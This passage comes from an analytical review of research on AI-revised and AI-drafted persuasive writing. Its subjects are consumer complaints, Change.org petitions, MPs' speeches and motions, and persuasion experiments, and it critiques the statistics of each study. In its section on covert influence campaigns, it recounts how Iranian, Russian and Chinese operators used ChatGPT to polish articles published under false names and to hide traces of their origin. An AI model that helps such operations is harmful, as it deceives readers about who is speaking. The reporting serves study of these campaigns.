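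The people who used AI may also have differed from those who didn't. Someone who turns to ChatGPT might keep better records or follow up with the company more persistently, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Or they might write badly and usually lose, which would make it look less useful. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), which used the same database, raises a similar concern that people who write certain kinds of complaint may also be better at helping to resolve them.

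### Allowing for who uses AI

Economists often address this problem with an instrumental variable, something that makes people more or less likely to use AI but has no other effect on the outcome. Shin and colleagues used two, both measured for the customer's postal area before ChatGPT existed. One was the share of households with internet access, which makes ChatGPT easier to use. The other was the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home, since people who find English difficult have more reason to use it.

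Suppose two groups of neighbourhoods are alike except for internet access. In the first group, customers use AI for 5% of complaints, and 40% of all complaints win relief. In the second, they use it for 10%, and 40.35% win relief. An extra 5 complaints in every 100 used AI, and the success rate rose by 0.35 points, so AI must have raised those complaints' chances by 0.35 / 0.05 = 7 points. This calculation compares the two groups of neighbourhoods, rather than people who chose AI with people who didn't.

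Shin and colleagues used a more complicated, two-step version. They first predicted how likely each complaint was to be AI-assisted, using the instruments along with local income, education and other factors. They then estimated AI's effect on relief while controlling for the error in that prediction, which stands in for whatever else led the customer to use AI. In the second step, they also controlled for an embedding of each complaint, so that they were comparing complaints with similar content.

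Shin and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The prediction errors suggested that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely than average to get relief. They therefore describe AI as an "equalizer" that helps people who struggle to make their case.

The method fails if the instruments affect relief in some other way. For example, customers in areas with many immigrants might have different kinds of dispute, or companies might treat them differently. To check, the researchers looked at 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If internet access or home language affected relief in some other way, it should have predicted relief in those years too, but neither did so to a statistically significant degree.

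This check on earlier data isn't sensitive enough to settle the matter, because the instruments have so little effect on AI use. If customers use AI for 5% of complaints in an area where 10% of residents speak another language at home, the study's estimates imply a figure of about 5.6% in an area where 50% do. If AI adds 6.9 percentage points to a complaint's chance of relief, the overall relief rate would differ between the two areas by only 0.04 points. The check couldn't rule out a direct effect more than ten times as large.

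Such a small difference would also be undetectable among the 244,407 complaints in the main analysis. The instruments alone therefore can't have produced an estimate with a margin of error of only 2 points. The estimated effect was also almost identical with each instrument. Most of the precision must come from comparing likely-AI complaints with similar human ones, and from assumptions about the form of the equations. The 6.9-point estimate is best treated as a careful comparison of similar complaints, which could still be wrong if their writers differed in ways the data don't record.

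An average for an area is also weak evidence about any one customer, since a person complaining from a largely Spanish-speaking neighbourhood may be a native English speaker.

Another source of doubt is that the detector might mistake a careful person's formal prose for AI writing, although its very low rate of false alarms before ChatGPT suggests that this was rare. The complaints it classed as human may be a bigger problem. When Shin and Kim drew 300 of these at random for their experiments, 84 were exact duplicates of others, and some looked like the work of legal agents. If companies take form letters less seriously, AI-assisted complaints will look more effective by comparison. Shin and Kim report that removing duplicates didn't change the direction or statistical significance of their results.

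### The same complaint in better words

AI may also have encouraged people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases may have been stronger or weaker than usual. To remove differences between people and between cases, Shin and colleagues ran experiments in which ChatGPT revised existing complaints. Only these experiments in the study test revision directly.

In a first survey, 212 people said what they would have ChatGPT improve in a set of real complaints if they wanted compensation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they most wanted more clarity (3.78), coherence (3.71) and professionalism (3.71). They cared less about sounding assertive (3.05), polite (2.86) or less emotional (2.82). Models often make a text calmer anyway, as they did in the experiments with climate tweets.

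ChatGPT then edited 20 short complaints in three ways, to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional. Another group of readers rated every kind of edited complaint higher than the originals on all three qualities. Shin and Kim think this is partly why revision works, since a customer doesn't have to guess which quality the person handling the complaint cares about.

In the main experiments, participants imagined that they handled complaints for a living. Each read several complaints about different cases and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money.

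| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Gain from editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 20, each edited in three ways | 0.31 points |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same 20 | 0.32 points |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 others, edited for clarity at about the same length | 0.17 points |

In a pilot study, participants rated 108 real complaints written before ChatGPT, half of which had won money from the company. The successful ones scored 0.53 points higher. Editing raised scores by more than half of that difference in the first two experiments and by about a third of it in the last.

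The edited complaints in the first two experiments were longer than the originals. A longer complaint may seem more thorough, and even if ChatGPT added no facts, it may have spelled out what the customer had only implied. When the researchers matched the lengths, the gain was about half as large (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31 points), which suggests that length mattered. But that experiment also used different complaints and tested only edits for clarity, which had gained 0.26 points in the first experiment, so those differences may explain some of the drop.

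Shin and Kim found a much larger gain of 0.74 points in an earlier experiment with 210 people. Those participants also rated every complaint for clarity, coherence and professionalism, which may have made them pay more attention to style.

Shin and colleagues call their finding a presentation effect: clearer or more professional wording leads to a better outcome even though the facts are the same. The experiments are good evidence that the effect exists, but the participants had no money to lose and no customer records to consult. A bank employee who can check whether a customer really was charged a fee twice may care less about how well the customer describes it.

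The experiments don't show why the wording matters. Clearer writing may help the reader see that the customer has a good case. Shin and Kim also suggest that a polished complaint may look like a lawyer's work, so the company gives way to avoid legal trouble. If that is the reason, the advantage should disappear once companies realise that anyone can produce such a letter in a minute.

### Change.org's staggered launch

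In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied a Change.org tool that drafts petitions instead of revising finished ones. The user enters a short description of a cause, a model from OpenAI writes the petition, and the user can edit the result.

The site tested the tool on some users in 2023 and launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the beginning of October. The Australian launch followed in late December, a delay Change.org employees attributed to internal logistics. For eleven weeks, Australians therefore used the site without the tool while people in otherwise similar countries had it.

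The researchers compared the countries with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in countries with the tool) − (change in Australia)

If the share of petitions that get a comment fell from 36% to 33% in Canada but rose from 34% to 35% in Australia, the estimated effect would be −3 − 1 = −4 percentage points. Subtracting Australia's change removes anything that affected both countries, such as the time of year or the spread of ordinary chatbots. The estimate is valid only if the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Corpus and colleagues found no significant difference between the trends in the 65 weeks before testing began.

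The researchers compared people who had access to the tool with people who didn't, which has the advantage of not depending on an AI detector. They used a detector only to estimate how many people used the tool. In the last full week before the tool launched in Australia, the detector flagged 67.9% of petitions in the three countries that already had it and 27.7% in Australia, where some people were presumably using outside chatbots.

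### Better petitions, no more support

The tool added about 54 words (49%) to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and raised petitions' reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike, as student essays and Reddit stories do after AI revision. The average similarity between two petitions' embeddings rose by 0.056, or 23%, from 0.240. The monthly share of petition titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1% before the tool to 4–5% afterwards.

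Fourteen graduate students rated a sample of 417 petitions from before and after the launch. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness. These are large gains, but the persuasiveness score measures whether the reasons seemed convincing and whether the petition could influence people, not whether the raters changed their own minds.

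None of this brought in more support. The main outcome, which Corpus and colleagues chose in advance, was the share of petitions that received at least one comment within 30 days. Only people who have signed a petition are invited to comment on it, so a comment signals strong support. The tool changed this share by an estimated −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The result is compatible with no effect or a moderate fall, but a rise of more than about a point is unlikely.

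The share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points. The fall is statistically significant if the researchers calculate the margin of error by treating petitions from the same month as related (p = 0.001), but not if they treat petitions from the same country as related (p = 0.07). They prefer the first method because four countries are too few for the second to be reliable.

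Neither method fully solves the problem of having only one comparison country. Anything unusual in Australia during those eleven weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the tool, and Australia held a national referendum in October 2023. The researchers got similar results when they compared each of the other countries with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India, which makes a purely Australian cause less likely.

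Ten signatures and one comment are low thresholds, but before the tool, only 39% of petitions got ten signatures and only 35% got a comment. The shares of petitions reaching higher thresholds also either fell or did not change significantly.

### People who wrote two petitions

Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who had the tool only for the second, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The researchers present this as support for their main result and say the decline was greater when people had the tool for their second petition.

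The evidence for that comparison is weak. Second petitions tended to do worse in every group, partly because people whose first petition did well are more likely to have been lucky. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25% among people who had gained access to the tool and by about 17% among those who never had it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The largest decline, 34%, was among people who had the tool for both petitions, so gaining access can't explain it. About two-thirds of the writers had also changed topic.

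These data therefore show neither benefit nor harm from the tool. They also don't support the idea that AI is an equalizer, because among people whose first petition got no comments, those with access to AI did no better the second time than those without it.

### Why the results differ

Corpus and colleagues tested some of the simplest explanations for the lack of improvement. The student ratings suggest that poor writing wasn't the cause. The tool also did not appear to attract many less skilled petitioners, since the number of people starting petitions stayed within the range predicted from earlier trends. The mix of topics hardly changed, and petitions on civic issues such as public safety and the environment showed no improvement either.

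The two studies also measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who didn't, while Corpus and colleagues measured what happened across a whole site when everyone could use it. Suppose the people in a town will sign a total of 1,000 petitions this year, however the petitions are written. If half the petitioners use AI and gain signatures that would have gone to the other half, the average number of signatures per petition stays the same. Comparing users with non-users would show a gain, but a site-wide measure like the one in the Change.org study would show none.

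Complaints seem less likely to compete in this way, since a refund for one customer needn't prevent a refund for another. But an understaffed company might give polished complaints more attention and the rest less, and neither study tested for this. Petitions may not compete directly either. Corpus and colleagues think that few people browse Change.org looking for something to sign, and that most arrive through links from friends, social media or the news.

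Even if petitions do not compete with one another, the results are consistent with a small benefit to individual petitioners. The tool raised the share of AI-written petitions by about 40 percentage points. An average rise of 1.3 points across all petitions, the upper end of the confidence interval, would therefore mean a gain of about 3 points for each additional AI-written petition. This is less than the 6.9 points estimated for complaints, though getting a comment is a different kind of success from getting a refund.

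Whether AI revises or drafts a message may also matter. In the complaint experiments, ChatGPT started from a customer's full account. Change.org's tool started from a short description, and a petition that lacks local detail may not move the people it concerns. Corpus and colleagues found that the words in petition titles became slightly less concrete, which is consistent with this idea but far from proving it. Drafting doesn't always make a message weaker, since in the British experiments by Röttger and colleagues, paragraphs that AI drafted from bullet points were more persuasive than the writers' own. No study has given petitioners a revision-only tool and measured its effect on signatures.

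A more likely reason, though also untested, is that a company must respond to a complaint, so better wording has at least one reader to influence, while nobody has to open a petition. If the hospital worker started one about the late bus, its success would depend first on how many neighbours received the link, however well it was written. Change.org could test this explanation by comparing signatures per visitor before and after the launch, but the researchers had only public data, which don't include visits.

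The tool might even have reduced the number of visitors. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people feel less attached to a petition that AI wrote for them, and so do less to promote it. They cite earlier research on ownership, but had no record of who shared petitions. If they are right, using AI to revise a petition should reduce promotion less than having AI write it, since students who used ChatGPT mainly for planning or reviewing felt about as much ownership of their essays as others did. Prose that sounded like AI may also have put readers off, since it can lower trust even without a label. Change.org didn't tell readers about AI use during the eleven weeks, and the researchers couldn't test whether readers suspected it.

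The last possibility is that good prose loses its value as a signal when everyone has it. A well-argued petition used to show that somebody cared enough to work on it. Before the tool was introduced, each extra point student raters gave a petition for persuasiveness was associated with 2.4 times the odds of getting a comment, compared with about 1.2 times afterwards. The link between persuasiveness and signatures weakened in a similar way. Both changes were statistically significant, but the corresponding changes for writing quality were not.

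This pattern would appear if readers had stopped treating good writing as a sign of commitment, but also if the writing had never mattered much. People who took trouble over a petition probably also took trouble to share it, and the sharing may have brought in the comments. Once anyone could produce good prose with the tool, the quality of the prose no longer indicated who would share their petition. The data can't separate these explanations.

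If polished writing works partly as a signal, the advantage in complaints may have shrunk since Shin and colleagues' data ended in March 2024. At that point, their detector flagged fewer than one complaint in ten, and they thought companies were unlikely to be checking for AI. No one has published comparable results for later complaints.

People who handle complaints now see far more AI writing. In November 2026, a senior Labour Party caseworker told the Guardian that it had grown from a trickle in 2024 to an avalanche (Kommersant, *The Guardian*, 2026). She said that half of the emails her team received involved AI in some way, and that this had made the work harder. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also had a surge of complaints that people compiled with AI (Brennan, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI to compile submissions*, 2026). It now advises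 people to "submit something short and to the point", but a model asked only to improve a brief complaint may well not produce that.

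## Case reports from politics and covert influence campaigns

Politicians' offices receive many AI-assisted complaints and also use language models for their own writing. Covert influence campaigns, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them, use the models too. Most of the evidence on both groups consists of admissions, guesses based on wording, and AI companies' accounts of what banned users did. Very little of it measures an effect on an audience.

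### Speeches, letters and motions

The most reliable evidence that a politician has used AI is the politician's own statement. The British MP Dr Luke Evans describes himself as the first to give a House of Commons speech written by ChatGPT, though this is an example of drafting rather than revision. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he gets more than 500 emails a week and that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches. A constituent who uses a model to polish a complaint may therefore get a reply that a model helped to write.

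Members and staff of the US Congress use AI to write speeches and news releases, sort constituents' mail and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both chambers have approved chatbots for official work. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "a lot of staff" use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. These accounts do not show how often staff begin with their own text or measure how voters responded.

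Others have tried to spot AI in the wording of speeches. Reader and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for phrases such as "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome counted "I rise to speak" 601 times in the two Houses of Parliament by about the end of August 2025, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same period of 2023. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat cited the phrase when he complained in the Commons about "ChatGPT generated press releases".

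The counts are weak evidence. Use of the phrase fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT was becoming more popular. The general election of July 2024 probably explains part of the fall, because Parliament didn't sit for several weeks. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, who may rely more on stock openings. Even if a model supplied the phrase, it could have written the whole speech or only tidied the first line.

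Written questions to ministers doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). Some of the increase would have happened without AI, because the same election left less time for asking questions in 2024.

### How reliable the parliamentary detectors are

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) uses a more careful method, with detectors built for British and Swedish parliamentary texts. In the UK, the researchers examined motions, which are formal proposals by MPs, rather than speeches. According to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026), they found that AI use had quadrupled in four years and that none of the MPs involved had disclosed it.

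To train the detectors, the researchers had a chatbot summarise each human-written parliamentary text and then write a new one from the summary, as Chalmers' *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* explains. Chalmers, the Swedish university where the team developed the method, describes the detectors as highly accurate. The detectors also colour-code the text to show which wording led to the result, so a reader can check the reasoning.

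That training teaches a detector to recognise text that a model drafted. If an MP writes a motion and has a model polish it, much more human wording may remain, and the detector could miss the model's involvement. The commercial detector in the study of financial complaints was similarly weak at detecting texts edited with ChatGPT.

False alarms matter too, because most motions are probably still written without AI. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-assisted motions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 50 motions in 1,000 had AI help, it would flag about 48 of those and about 10 human ones, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong. Its flags would be useful for tracking a trend across Parliament but a poor basis for accusing a particular MP.

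A four-year comparison also probably starts around 2022, when hardly anyone had ChatGPT. Many of the earliest flags may therefore be false positives. If so, real use started near zero and has grown more than fourfold.

### Fake journalists with revised articles

AI companies have better evidence of revision than outsiders because they can see what users pasted in and what they asked for. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns, one run from Iran and one from Russia.

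The Iranian campaign is the clearest known case of covert revision. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve English-language articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and adapt them to the target publications. They submitted the articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

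OpenAI rated the articles category 4 and the comments category 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 that ranks how far a campaign spreads, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles had the readers of real publications, while the comments came from accounts that few people followed. OpenAI has seen the same pattern across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed. The ratings therefore don't show that revision works better than drafting. The scale also measures spread, so an article can score highly without changing anyone's mind.

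Revision may have helped the articles get past editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, said AI helped the operators produce text that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But nobody has reported how many submissions editors rejected, or whether they would have accepted the unrevised drafts.

One editor's account suggests that trust mattered at least as much as prose. In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) describes how a column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher found the column thoughtful and didn't check who the author was, because it came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. PeaceVoice said it hadn't known about the deception and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Such rules would not have solved the main problem, which was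 the false name. Mina notes that the arguments in these articles weren't necessarily false, but readers were misled about who was making them.

Revision removes traces of who the writer is, which is a drawback for ordinary writers but can be the purpose for a covert operator. Such traces can reveal where an operator is from. The website of a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 presented itself as an Israeli institute of experts, but it called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* is the Russian word for a traffic light. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the website's articles hadn't come from OpenAI's models. The operators did use ChatGPT for promotional posts, and instructed it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Those posts typically got few views.

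### How much of a covert campaign is editing

The Russian campaign in OpenAI's October report targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI put it in category 5, the highest rating it has given. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create material for the public. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they also used it to translate and edit materials and to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

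Some of the campaign's false stories spread widely enough to draw official denials. In those cases, a forged source probably mattered more than the wording. The campaign also ran a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what the centre published was their own research. OpenAI warned against trusting the operators' internal accounts of their success, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

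OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports about campaigns against critics of the government. The reports weren't meant for the public. ChatGPT refused the same user's request for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the status reports suggested that the campaign later went ahead without its help.

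The table separates work on existing text from the rest of each campaign.

| Campaign | Work on existing text | New text | Outside ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian fake journalists | Edited long articles | Comments, pitches to editors, internal reports | Fake profiles; contact with editors |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Translated and edited materials | Internal reports, fake documents, scripts | Front organisation with real employees |
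| Russian "institute" in Israel | Summarised its channels' activity in Russian | Promotional posts and replies | Website with mostly copied articles |
| Russian network called Rybar | Translated content | Posts and batches of comments | Accounts on X and Telegram |
| Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports | Asked for a campaign plan; the model refused | Thousands of fake accounts; forged documents |

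The February report also contains a rough natural experiment. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. If the posts in a batch were about equally well written, the wording can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI thinks the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that published the posts.

These reports are a biased sample because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and sees only what happens on its own service. An operator who revises text with a model running on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. The reports therefore show that covert revision happens, but not how common it is.

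### A propaganda site that switched from copying to rewriting

Researchers have measured reader responses for one covert campaign that used a language model to rework text. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. It published invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, among many ordinary news stories taken from other sites. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023.

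Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and Russia's RT, and changed little except the name of the source. After that date, they published reworded versions of stories that came largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers matched many of these versions to their originals by shared facts, quotations and images. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

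Notes that the model had accidentally left in other articles showed that the operators wanted it to criticise American support for Ukraine, for example, or favour Republicans over Democrats. The rewriting therefore kept much of the factual content and changed the framing. The operators were using other people's text, so the model was not helping writers say what they meant. The slant was deliberate, unlike the drift in the network model by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

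After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. They couldn't rule out other changes at the same time, such as more staff. The operators also used AI to score articles for selection, so rewriting may not be the only use of AI that saved time.

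Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a broader range of topics. They had software estimate how much of each article was about each of 28 topics, then calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article devoted to topic i. H is zero if an article covers only one topic and rises as the article spreads across more. The average H rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%, although the paper calls the new figure "almost twice" the old one.

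This is an odd way to measure a website's breadth. It averages the entropy of individual articles, so it shows that articles mixed more topics on average. A site could start covering sport, science and cooking without any rise in H, as long as each article kept to one subject. The change of sources is better evidence for the claim. The operators had relied on sites that already had the slant they wanted, but the model could translate Russian articles and add that slant to mainstream reports.

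### Whether the rewritten articles persuaded more

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed the articles to 880 American adults, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5 and judged the website's credibility.

Both kinds of article made readers more likely than non-readers to agree with the claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in credibility was also not significant (0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.513). The operators apparently produced many more articles with no loss or gain in persuasiveness.

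The experiment can't isolate the effect of rewriting because it compares the website's articles from before and after the switch, which came from different sources. If Fox News stories about Ukraine were less persuasive to begin with than those from The Gateway Pundit, and the model's slant made up the difference, the results would look the same as if rewriting had no effect. Showing some readers an original Fox News story and others the rewritten version would distinguish between these possibilities.

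Ten articles per period is also a small sample of a site that published thousands, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. The study also doesn't explain DC Weekly's biggest success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media. The surrounding rewritten news probably made the site look real. Rewriting may have helped the operators most by preventing anyone from finding the original articles by searching for a sentence.

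### Messages that AI drafted

Experiments on drafting also find AI and human political messages roughly equal in persuasiveness. For *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. People read a message by a model, a message by a member of the public, or a neutral text. The topics included a carbon tax, paid parental leave and a ban on assault weapons. The AI messages changed people's views about as much as the human ones did.

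Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. To put the results on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average for AI − average for humans) / SD

SD is the typical spread of individual results, and J is a small correction for studies with few participants. A g of 0.2 usually counts as a small effect. The combined estimate was 0.02 (p = 0.53), which is practically no difference.

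However, the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. About 76% of the variation seems to reflect real differences between the studies, such as the model, the topic or whether the AI held a conversation. Seven studies are too few to establish which of these matters most. Although the average is close to zero, AI may have been clearly better in some situations and clearly worse in others.

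The meta-analysis also isn't independent support for Bai and colleagues' findings, because it includes two of their experiments. More than half of its participants were in studies where the AI could argue with them, which a leaflet or post can't do. The newest model in any of the studies is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average doesn't show how persuasive current models are.

### Why drafting results say little about revising a campaign's message

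Suppose a campaign to restore the late bus already has a leaflet about a hospital worker's walk home. Drafting experiments estimate the difference between how far an AI-drafted leaflet and the campaign's own leaflet would move an average reader, but the campaign needs to know how much that effect would change if a model revised its existing leaflet.

The campaign can't work out r just from knowing that a and h are equal. AI messages seem to persuade more through facts and logic, and human messages more through a distinctive author. A revision that keeps the hospital worker's story and adds passenger numbers might be more persuasive than either leaflet. If the model replaces the story with a summary of the benefits of public transport, the revision might be less persuasive than both.

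How much a model can improve a message also depends on the quality of the original. Bai and colleagues compared messages drafted by AI with ones written by ordinary people, but a party's leaflet may come from professionals who have already tested it on voters. A model would have less room to improve such a leaflet and more chance of making it worse. The same caution applies to the British persuasion study, which also tested drafting.

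In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had models revise existing political text, including news articles, Reddit arguments and diplomats' posts on X. The models paraphrased each text, strengthened its persuasion or made the persuasion subtler. They also wrote new texts from one-sentence summaries.

The researchers then tested whether other language models could recognise the English texts as persuasive. Detection scores hardly changed after paraphrasing (down 0.67% on average). They rose by 5.33% when the model had strengthened the persuasion and fell by 20.42% when the model had made the persuasion subtler. Drafted texts were the easiest to recognise, scoring 9.75% higher than the human originals. Revision and drafting thus produced noticeably different texts from the same material. However, the researchers did not measure readers' opinions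 before and after reading, so the detection scores do not show whether the texts persuaded anyone.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* comes closer to a direct test because it starts from messages that a campaign's accounts post repeatedly. People tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The researchers compared repeated copies of a message with AI paraphrases of it. Because they tested repetition with varied wording, the study can't show whether a single revised message persuades better than the original.

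The best direct evidence on whether revision affects political opinion is still the gun-policy experiment by Argyle and colleagues, which found no increase in persuasion. But its assistant was meant not to change policy arguments, and a campaign trying to win votes would have little reason to accept that limit.
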